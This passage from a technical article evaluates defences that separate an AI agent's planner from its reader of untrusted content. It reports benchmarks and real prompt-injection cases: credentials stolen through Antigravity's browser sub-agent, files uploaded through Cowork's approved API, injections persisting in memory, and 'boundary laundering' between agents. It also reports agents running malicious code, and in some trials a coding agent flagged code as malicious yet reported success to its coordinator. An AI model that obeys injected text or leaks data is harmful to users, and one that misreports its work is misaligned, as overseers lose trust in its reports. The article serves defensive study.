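Foerster and colleagues also gave the actor instructions for routines that most tasks need, such as closing cookie notices and recovering from a failed click. The resulting plans are much longer than CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo. The middle column below shows an earlier desktop version without the verification step or the planning advice.

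| Average per plan | CaMeL on AgentDojo | Earlier desktop version | CaMeL-NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 52 | 72 | 213 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |

About half of the steps in a CaMeL-NOVA plan are fallbacks that never run, but they are still worth writing. Given three attempts at each of the same 60 tasks, the earlier version solved 11 and CaMeL-NOVA solved 35. The earlier version completed only short tasks, such as changing a font size, because one unexpected screen was enough to make it fail.

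### What "57% of frontier performance" means

The tests used OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in real desktop programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. Scripts check the results of 339 tasks, and the other 30 count as successes by default. Foerster and colleagues first ran three ordinary agents, allowing at most 15 steps per task. They then used each agent's model as the reader in CaMeL-NOVA and gave it only the tasks it had solved alone.

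| Model reading the screen | Tasks it had solved alone | Solved with separation, one attempt | Solved with separation, within five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60 | 25 (42%) | 39 (65%) |
| OpenCUA-32B | 76 | 22 (29%) | 48 (63%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 | 31 (28%) | 62 (57%) |

The headline claim that the design retains up to 57% of frontier models' performance comes from the last row, where the separated agent had five attempts at tasks that the ordinary agent had solved in one. With one attempt each, the figure is 28%.

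The 57% is a *pass@k* score, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. This makes the result look better than it would in practice, because a benchmark has a script that recognises the successful attempt, while a user would have to work out which of five results was right. Foerster and colleagues acknowledge that pass@k is an upper bound that assumes perfect selection. They point out that the actor can write several plans in parallel, since no plan depends on an earlier failure, but a good way of choosing among them has yet to be built. Repeated attempts are also riskier outside a benchmark, because if only the fifth attempt at the hotel errand succeeds, the first four may already have booked rooms.

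Extra attempts also helped less than one might expect. If every attempt had an independent 28% chance of success, five attempts would solve 81% of the tasks, but Claude solved 57%. Some tasks seem nearly impossible for the separated agent however often it tries, although Claude reached about 73% within 20 attempts.

The 28% isn't a fair measure either. An ordinary agent would probably fail some of the 109 tasks if it repeated them, and the separated agent got no credit for tasks that only it could solve. But the 15-step limit held the ordinary Claude agent to 37.7% on OSWorld, while its published score with 50 steps is 58.1%. Separation might appear to lose more work when compared with that stronger version.

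Foerster and colleagues also report that separation improved small models by up to 19%, but this again compares several attempts with separation, here three, to one attempt without it. With a single attempt at each of the 339 tasks, UI-TARS solved 51 with separation and 60 without, even though a much larger model wrote the plans in the separated setup.

### Counting approvals as well as completed tasks

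Kolluri and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, argue that a fair measure of the lost work must count the human approvals an agent needs as well as the tasks it completes. An agent with labels can act without asking for approval when ordinary code can confirm that the action is allowed.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* illustrates this with an agent that answers a user's email. One message, from Priya, contains a preview of the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who isn't authorised to see them. If the agent has read both messages and drafts a reply to Marco, the labels show that he may not be allowed to read everything the draft is based on, so the system asks the user before sending it. If Priya had copied Marco on her message, the agent could send the reply without asking.

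Kolluri and colleagues propose two measures of this kind of autonomy. Let *v* be the number of actions in a task that a person must approve because the policy can't approve them automatically.

- *Human-in-the-loop load* is the sum of *v* over all the tasks the agent completes.
- *TCR@k*, the task completion rate with at most *k* interventions, is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with *v* ≤ *k*.

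TCR@0 therefore measures the share of tasks the agent completes without help, and TCR@∞ is the ordinary utility figure. Suppose an agent attempts four tasks. It completes the first without help, the second with one approval, and the third with three approvals, and it fails the fourth. Its load is 4, its TCR@0 is 25%, its TCR@1 is 50%, and its TCR@∞ is 75%.

These are the AgentDojo results with GPT-5, averaged over repeated runs:

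| Agent | Completed with no approvals | Completed with at most one | Completed with unlimited approvals | Total approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action | 35.1% | 63.2% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Same agent, with labels | 43.4% | 66.2% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 72.7% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| PRUDENTIA | 72.7% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

PRUDENTIA, which takes the policies into account when planning, completed as many tasks alone as the ordinary agent did with unlimited help. On this measure, the protection doesn't reduce the number of completed tasks, and it spares the user about six out of seven interruptions.

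The results on WASP, a benchmark of attacks on browser agents, are even more favourable. The ordinary agent needed between 1.0 and 3.7 approvals per task, depending on the model and the website, while PRUDENTIA needed none. PRUDENTIA also completed at least as many tasks in every comparison, because the injections could not divert it. But the user's tasks were only to comment on a post or vote for it, which the actor can do without access to the post's text.

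The argument is strongest for products that ask before every important action. Claude Code's auto mode lets a classifier approve many actions, so labels would save its users fewer interruptions, though they would still offer a firmer guarantee. The load can also be low because it leaves out failed tasks. With GPT-4o, FIDES needed only 7.8 approvals, but it completed 56.3% of tasks, compared with 72.2% for the ordinary agent. Kolluri and colleagues also assume that people reject every harmful request, which is optimistic given how readily Claude Code's users approved requests.

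### Tokens and time

Hiding text from the actor usually means more model calls. Kolluri and colleagues estimated the average price of an AgentDojo task with GPT-4o, and counted the turns that agents took with o4-mini:

| Agent | Banking task | Travel task | Turns per travel task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent with labels | 0.4 cents | 1.1 cents | 6.5 |
| FIDES | 1.5 cents | 3.3 cents | 8.0 |
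| PRUDENTIA | 3.9 cents | 6.3 cents | 12.3 |

Kolluri and colleagues didn't record how long the tasks took, but the number of turns gives a rough idea of the delay. PRUDENTIA uses some turns to decide whether to open a variable. On WASP, where the actor didn't need to open anything, it took about as many turns as the ordinary agent. Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce this overhead and expect that developers could reduce it considerably.

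The timing of the actor's planning can matter more than whether it sees the page. CaMeL-NOVA used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent. Foerster and colleagues also built a version on FIDES, in which the actor chooses one step at a time and may see the yes-or-no answers. The FIDES version used 29.6 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, because the actor had to process the whole history again at every step. Its model calls for the same 17 tasks cost $76.07, compared with $5.40 for CaMeL-NOVA. On a larger set of 60 tasks, the two versions solved 40 and 39 within five attempts.

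### Whether developers have adopted strict separation

An employee of the security company Sophos wrote in SC Media that no mainstream agent product has adopted CaMeL or the dual LLM pattern, naming Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI. Claude Code's web tool does have a separate model call read most pages, but the main model then receives ordinary prose.

Microsoft's developer tools are a partial exception. In May 2026, the company added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes the feature as experimental, and developers have to switch it on. Once it is on, the framework hides untrusted tool results behind opaque variables by default, much as the original FIDES does.

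Microsoft's documentation still lists the feature as experimental and available only in Python. The reader answers one question at a time and can't carry out a longer investigation. According to Microsoft's May announcement, the output of a tool that the developer forgot to label is trusted by default, but according to the documentation, it is untrusted unless the developer changes the setting. The documentation also describes a trial mode that records violations without blocking anything, so a developer can estimate how much of a particular agent's work would be lost before enforcing the policies.

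Microsoft and GitHub have also built experimental label tracking into GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal. Users have to turn it on with a hidden setting, and its policies cover only some of the tools on GitHub's own server. The protection is available to developers in both products but is off by default.

### What better models can recover

Some of the work is lost to bad planning, and planning should improve. Foerster and colleagues had nine models write plans for the same 17 OSWorld tasks. Within five attempts, GPT-5 solved 12 and Grok-4 solved 10, while the other seven solved between 4 and 6 each. The weaker models left out fallback branches or had no strategy for navigating a complicated program.

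But newer models didn't always do better. GPT-5.1 solved only 6 of the 17 tasks, half as many as GPT-5, which itself solved only 3 on its first attempt. With so few tasks, these differences may partly be luck.

Kolluri and colleagues report more encouraging results. PRUDENTIA completed 42.5% of AgentDojo tasks without help on GPT-4o and 72.7% on GPT-5. On GPT-4o it did worse than FIDES, so knowing the policies seems to help only if the model is good enough at planning around them.

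An actor that plans well can also handle some tasks that seem to require a view of the page. One OSWorld task asks for the natural products database on drugs.com. The site has no obvious button for it, and the link is on a page of drug categories. The actor can't know this, but it can plan to try the site's search box, then look for broader categories, and have the reader check each page.

Even a good plan can fail for a reason nobody foresaw. *Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) argues that a plan covering every possibility becomes either too complex to analyse or too permissive to protect anything. Its system coordinates several agents and starts with a short plan. An agent that fails at its part picks a reason from a fixed list. The planning model sees only that reason and chooses from a fixed set of repairs, and ordinary code checks the new plan against the policies. This resembles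 Jacob and colleagues' suggestion that CaMeL's actor could safely learn why its program had failed.

Without attacks, Kaer completed 64.3% of tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and 65.7% with GPT-5.6 Terra. ControlValve, a defence that can replan only within limits set at the start, completed 54.3% with Sol and 34.3% with Terra. Mallick and colleagues designed the benchmark around tasks that need replanning, so it suits their system. They also found that the fixed list of reasons slightly reduced utility on some tasks, presumably because it left out details the planning model could have used.

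Better planning can't recover tasks in which the page supplies the steps. Suppose a setup guide has ten steps, each of which is one of 20 commands. The actor could handle all 20¹⁰ possible guides (about 10 trillion) with a short loop that asks the reader which command comes next and then runs it. Every answer would pass the schema. But whoever wrote the page would choose the actions and their order, which separation is meant to prevent. That may be acceptable if all 20 commands are harmless in any order, but if one of them deletes files or sends email, someone has to read the guide before the agent follows it.

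## Whether the reader really has less power: network access, shared memory and chains of agents

Separation adds work, and it improves security only if the reader really is less powerful than the actor. The reader's power depends on its tools, but also on what its web requests can contain, which files it shares with other agents, and what those agents do with its messages. Designers usually judge it by its tools. By that test, the reader on the hotel errand looks harmless, because it has no email account, no card and no access to the travel folder.

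### What a web request can carry

To open a page, a browser sends the page's address to a server, and whoever runs the server can keep a record of it. A search on a booking site may put the dates and number of guests in the address. An agent that writes its own addresses can put any text it has access to into them, so it can use a web-reading tool to send messages.

Suppose the actor asks a browsing sub-agent to find the price and rating of Hotel C for Maria Lind, passport number 305117492, who wants three nights in May and will pay up to €200 a night. The sub-agent can only open web pages. A hidden instruction on Hotel C's page could still make it request a page from the attacker's server with the passport number in the address, then return the correct price and rating. Checking the return value would not reveal the theft, because it would not contain the passport number.

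The actor should give a sub-agent only the information its subtask needs. To read a rating, the sub-agent needs the address of the page, and to find a price, it also needs the dates and the number of guests. The actor can withhold the name, passport number and card details until the booking. It should also keep the €200 limit to itself, because a hotel that knew the limit could raise its price. A hijacked sub-agent could then reveal little more than the hotel would learn from an ordinary search.

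Some subtasks need private details. For example, a sub-agent needs the booking number to check whether a hotel has confirmed a reservation. The designer can then restrict the requests the sub-agent can make instead. The reader in Willison's dual LLM pattern has no network access, so it can't follow a link to a page it needs.

A compromise is to let the reader choose among the links on a page while ordinary code makes the request. The reader then can't write a passport number into an address, but its choice of links can still leak information. If the attacker's page offers 16 links, each choice can reveal up to log₂ 16 = 4 bits to the server. A nine-digit number contains about 30 bits, so eight choices could reveal it, and a filter that searched the addresses for the number would find nothing. Withholding the number from the reader prevents both kinds of leak.

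### Google Antigravity

PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes a November 2025 demonstration against Antigravity, Google's then-new code editor. The user asked for help with a new feature and linked to an online guide that contained an injection. The main agent read the guide and collected credentials and code from the user's project. It then started a browser sub-agent and told it to open an address that contained the stolen data and pointed to a server the attacker was watching.

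The Antigravity case shows that a sub-agent can be dangerous even if all it does is browse. The sub-agent didn't have to read anything hostile, because the main agent supplied both the data and the destination. The main agent had read the page itself while holding powerful tools, so the case doesn't show that separating the reader from the actor fails.

Antigravity had protections that looked relevant:

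- A list limited which sites the browser could visit, but the default list included a public service where anyone can create an address and watch the requests that arrive.
- A default setting barred the agent from the credentials file, but it only restricted the file-reading tool. The agent read the file through the terminal.
- The recommended settings let the agent decide when to ask for human review. Antigravity also encourages users to run several agents in the background, where they are less likely to notice a problem.

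PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of AI products, reports a single demonstration and no success rate. The attack also worked only if the user had turned on the browser feature, although PromptArmor found three other ways to steal data that didn't need it.

Embrace The Red's independent investigation, *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, supports the main finding. It describes how an injection could send out the contents of a credentials file through Antigravity's tool for reading web pages, without the user's approval. Antigravity inherited this flaw from Windsurf, an editor whose code Google had licensed. Embrace The Red had reported the flaw to Windsurf in May 2025.

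Google warned users about data theft when they first opened Antigravity. PromptArmor took this to mean that Google already knew of the risk, and published the flaw without first reporting it privately. According to Embrace The Red, Google began listing the problems publicly after researchers reported them, and said it was working on fixes.

CyberScoop reports that Antigravity's Secure Mode, which was supposed to restrict the agent, never checked calls to one built-in tool, so an attacker could run code on the user's machine. Pillar Security reported the flaw on 6 January 2026, and Google patched it on 28 February. 0DIN's *Faking the Pipeline* describes a theft in which the chat window sent out the data by loading an image. A reader with no network tool could leak data the same way if the program displaying its answer loads images from addresses the reader wrote.

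Opening a page is a way of communicating. In an online discussion of the PromptArmor case, malisper and ArcHound disagreed about whether the sub-agent had changed anything outside the system. ArcHound argued that the sub-agent had only sent a request, but accepted that a request counts if a rule treats external communication like a change of state, as Meta's Rule of Two does.

### Claude Cowork and the approved address

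A list of approved sites can fail even if every site on it is reputable. Claude Cowork's virtual machine can contact only approved addresses, which have to include Anthropic's own API because Cowork can't work without it. Anthropic says an outside party reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could make Claude upload other files through this API to the attacker's Anthropic account. The software that filtered outgoing traffic checked only the destination, which was on the list.

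Anthropic added a second check inside the virtual machine. It accepts only requests that carry the credential issued to that machine for the current session, so an upload to someone else's account fails. The check has to run inside the machine because Anthropic's servers can't tell a Cowork request apart from any other customer's request.

Anthropic concluded that putting an address on the list grants access to every function there. On the hotel errand, a designer might approve a large booking site so that the reader can look up prices. If the reader is logged in and the site lets guests message hotels, the designer has also given the reader a way to write to Hotel C.

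Developers can also move components across a boundary as a product develops. Anthropic first ran the whole Cowork agent inside the virtual machine, then moved the agent outside because any failure of the machine made Cowork unusable. The code the agent runs stayed inside, and Anthropic considers the move's effect on security minimal. It also moved local tools connected through MCP outside, so the virtual machine's limits don't apply to them, and users or their administrators have to decide whether to trust each one.

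### Files, logs and memory

A schema controls what the reader returns, but the actor may also read something the reader has saved. Suppose the reader can keep notes in a shared folder to speed up later searches. An injection on Hotel C's page makes it note there that the hotel requires a passport scan by email. The reader returns the right price, and nothing goes wrong that day. A month later, the user plans another trip, and the actor opens the notes before it starts. The attacker's text reaches the actor without passing through the return value, in a session that involved no hostile page.

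Anthropic lists several places where an injection can persist, including an agent's long-term memory, its instruction files, shared folders and the saved state of scheduled agents. An injection in any of them loads again each time the agent starts. Anthropic expects that checking these places at the start of a session will have to become more common.

The company's own staff nearly created such a case. After the exercise in which Claude Code sent credentials to an outside address, they discussed the successful prompt in the company's Slack and included its text. Someone then pointed out that some internal agents read Slack, so the staff added a distinctive marker to the discussion to help them notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

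An agent can also find hostile text that nobody asked it to read. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) asked a group of agents to describe a harmless file. The agents described it, then explored the folder, found a malicious file that the researchers kept there for other tests, and ran it.

The simplest protection is to prevent the reader from writing anywhere the actor will later read. If the two must share files, the software should store each text's label with the text and restore the label when an agent opens the file. Logs need the same treatment, because an actor investigating an error may read a log containing text from a hostile page.

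### Chains of agents

Larger systems often have a coordinating agent that divides a task among specialists. One might browse, another read files and a third run code. The specialists send back results and status reports, such as a note that a step has failed. The coordinator uses the status reports to decide what to do next, so a false report can change the control flow even if the system treats the results as untrusted.

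Triedman and colleagues tested this on three open-source systems, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, mostly in their default set-ups. The user asked the system to open a web page, and the page's content caused a specialist agent to report a false problem. The attack counted as a success if the system then tried to run code that would give the attacker control of the computer. The table shows how often attacks succeeded in 60 trials of each combination of system and model. The last row shows how often the agents ran malicious code when the user asked for it directly.

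| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, coordinator with a task record | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, coordinator only | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, agents in fixed order | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| Crew AI | 62% | 43% | – | – |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |
| Direct request, all systems | 0% | 6% | 37% | 41% |

Triedman and colleagues summarise these results as average success rates of 45% to 64%. Those averages are unreliable, because the 58% given for AutoGen's fixed order is lower than the rate for every model in that row. Among the individual models, GPT-4o never ran the malicious code when asked directly, but groups of agents using GPT-4o tried to run it in 58% to 90% of trials. Injections copied from earlier research almost never worked on the same systems.

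A specialist agent's caution often failed to protect the group. In several Crew AI trials, the coding agent recognised that the code was malicious and wrote a warning into it, but reported success to the coordinator, which then ordered the code to run. In an AutoGen trial, one agent refused to write the code and another wrote it instead.

These models date from 2024, and current ones would probably resist more of the attacks. The three systems also divided the work without a security boundary, since each agent could see part of the others' history. But *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) still found that, in a test system of six agents, injections passed from one agent to another succeeded 31% of the time, and those that spread through the coordinator succeeded 28% of the time. Injections spread through the coordinator did the most damage per success, because one compromised agent could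 corrupt the whole system's work.

### When separately protected agents exchange messages

Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each of them runs CaMeL. They used three agents that ran on GPT-5.2. A coordinator received the user's request, a second agent could read a database, and a third could send messages. The user asked for a summary of some job applications to be sent to a colleague on Slack, and the database contained an injection.

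1. The database agent fetched the records. Its actor never read them, so its plan didn't change.
2. The coordinator's reader summarised the records. The coordinator's actor didn't read them either.
3. The coordinator's program inserted the summary into its request to the messaging agent.
4. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user. Its actor read the injected text and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

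Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*. Each agent followed CaMeL's rules, but the text lost its untrusted status when it passed from one agent to the next. They also prove that whenever a group has at least two agents arranged in a hierarchy, and any of their tools returns untrusted content, some user request will let that content change the group's control flow. The proof assumes only that users can ask an agent to call a tool and use the result in a later call. Two agents are enough, because a coordinator can call a specialist, receive hostile text, and include it in the next request to the same specialist.

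The remedy, *multi-CaMeL*, divides each message into an instruction and a set of opaque variables. For the hotel errand, the difference would look like this:

```
# separate CaMeL agents: outside text becomes part of the instruction
email_agent("Send the user this summary: " + summary)

# multi-CaMeL: outside text travels separately
email_agent(
    message   = "Send the user the text stored in 'summary'.",
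    variables = {"summary": summary}
)
```

The second agent's actor reads only `message`. The interpreter rejects the call if any part of `message` depends on a tool's output, so the protection doesn't rely on the coordinator following the rule. The variables keep their labels when they are passed on, so the second agent can apply the same policies to them.

On the multi-agent version of AgentDojo, Peters-Gill and colleagues made 949 attack attempts with each of five models:

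| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages in the middle column correspond to nine successful attacks in 4,745 attempts. All nine were cases of boundary laundering, and Multi-CaMeL stopped them all. That supports the explanation, but nine cases are weak evidence of how common such attacks would be if attackers targeted this weakness.

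GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any of these defences, probably more because the benchmark's attacks were weak than because the model is robust. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which attackers could see the whole conversation. Success rates across the 13 models ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%, even though an attack counted only if it also hid what it had done.

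If every agent already runs CaMeL, adding multi-CaMeL reduces task completion only slightly. On 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark about managing industrial equipment, giving each agent CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, these losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Some tasks failed because the plan couldn't adapt to an unexpected answer. If a specialist couldn't find data for the requested dates, it sometimes returned data for other dates, and the coordinator's program continued without detecting the mismatch. On the hotel errand, the agent might compare prices for different weekends.

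Multi-CaMeL doesn't prevent branch steering. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their tests without data-flow policies, so the results don't show how well such policies would work across several agents. The current software also inherits one of the gaps that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL's tracking, through which untrusted text could in principle reach an instruction.

The guarantee covers only groups in which each specialist has a single coordinator and starts every job afresh. If a specialist remembers earlier conversations, text from an old job can influence a new one. Groups that communicate through shared memory or message queues remain an open problem.

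### Checking each sub-agent's program before it runs

CaMeL relies on its own interpreter to enforce the boundary. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) instead uses a *type checker*, a standard part of many programming languages that rejects a program if its parts don't fit together. In the paper's system, ELBA, every agent acts by writing Haskell programs. A Haskell program's type describes both its result and its *effects*, meaning what it may do to the outside world.

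For the hotel errand, a developer might declare types like these:

```
openPage :: Hotel -> HotelIO Page      -- may use the network
book     :: Hotel -> HotelIO Receipt   -- may make a booking

trip     :: HotelIO Receipt            -- expected from the main agent
rating   :: Int                        -- expected from the page reader
```

`HotelIO` marks programs that may use the two hotel functions and have no other effects. The main agent's program must have this type, so it can open hotel pages and make a booking but can't send email. The sub-agent that reads a page must produce an `Int`, a plain integer with no effects. If an injection makes the sub-agent write a program that contacts a server, the type checker rejects the program before it runs. This blocks the route by which Maria Lind's passport number leaked.

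A sub-agent that continues the main agent's work gets the same type and therefore the same limits. The main agent can give it a stricter type but not a looser one. ELBA also makes some checks while the program runs. For example, an agent can open a file only if it holds a token for the folder containing that file, and it can pass a sub-agent a token for a smaller part of the folder.

A sub-agent in ELBA, unlike a reader in the dual LLM pattern, may use tools after reading untrusted content if its labels allow it. In the main tests, Zhou and colleagues enforced a rule like the one David C discussed, under which an agent that reads someone's text keeps only that person's privileges.

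They tested ELBA on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. None of the benchmark's ordinary attacks succeeded, even with the policies switched off. They therefore simulated the worst case by making any sub-agent that read an injection carry it out. Each figure is out of 735 runs:

| Model | Attacks resisted, without → with policies | Tasks completed, without → with policies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 425 → 735 | 523 → 351 |
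| Claude Opus 4.8 | 460 → 735 | 557 → 312 |
| GPT-5.4 | 621 → 735 | 558 → 338 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 540 → 735 | 494 → 294 |

The benchmark wrongly counted 29 runs as successful attacks. Zhou and colleagues checked each one and corrected the count. The policies stopped every attack but reduced completed tasks by between a third and 44%. With policies on, ELBA still completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL. Some of that advantage may come from differences between the two systems' policies, which nobody has standardised.

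Zhou and colleagues prove that if the language enforces a property for every program that passes the type checker, the property holds for the whole system. This result holds only if the developer writes the surrounding code in the same language, including the code that retries failed steps. The type checker enforces only the rule the developer chose, so if that rule lets a sub-agent request any address, the sub-agent can still send out any private details it knows.

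### Telling a real boundary from a nominal one

The cases above suggest six checks for a designer or reviewer:

1. **List every private detail in the reader's context and assume that its web requests will reveal them.** The passport number in Maria Lind's hotel search fails this check.
2. **For each approved address, find out what a visitor can do there and who can receive the data.** Cowork's files left through Anthropic's own interface, and Antigravity's default list included a service that anyone could monitor.
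3. **Make sure every tool goes through the check.** Antigravity's file setting didn't cover the terminal, and its Secure Mode missed a built-in tool.
4. **Find every place where the reader can write and the actor may later read.** Anthropic's staff overlooked this when they posted a working attack in Slack.
5. **Follow a piece of untrusted text from agent to agent and see whether it keeps its label.** In the group of separate CaMeL agents, it lost the label when the coordinator put it into a request.
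6. **Make the reader obey the attacker and see what happens.** ELBA without policies resisted every ordinary attack, but up to 42% of attacks succeeded once Zhou and colleagues forced its sub-agents to comply.
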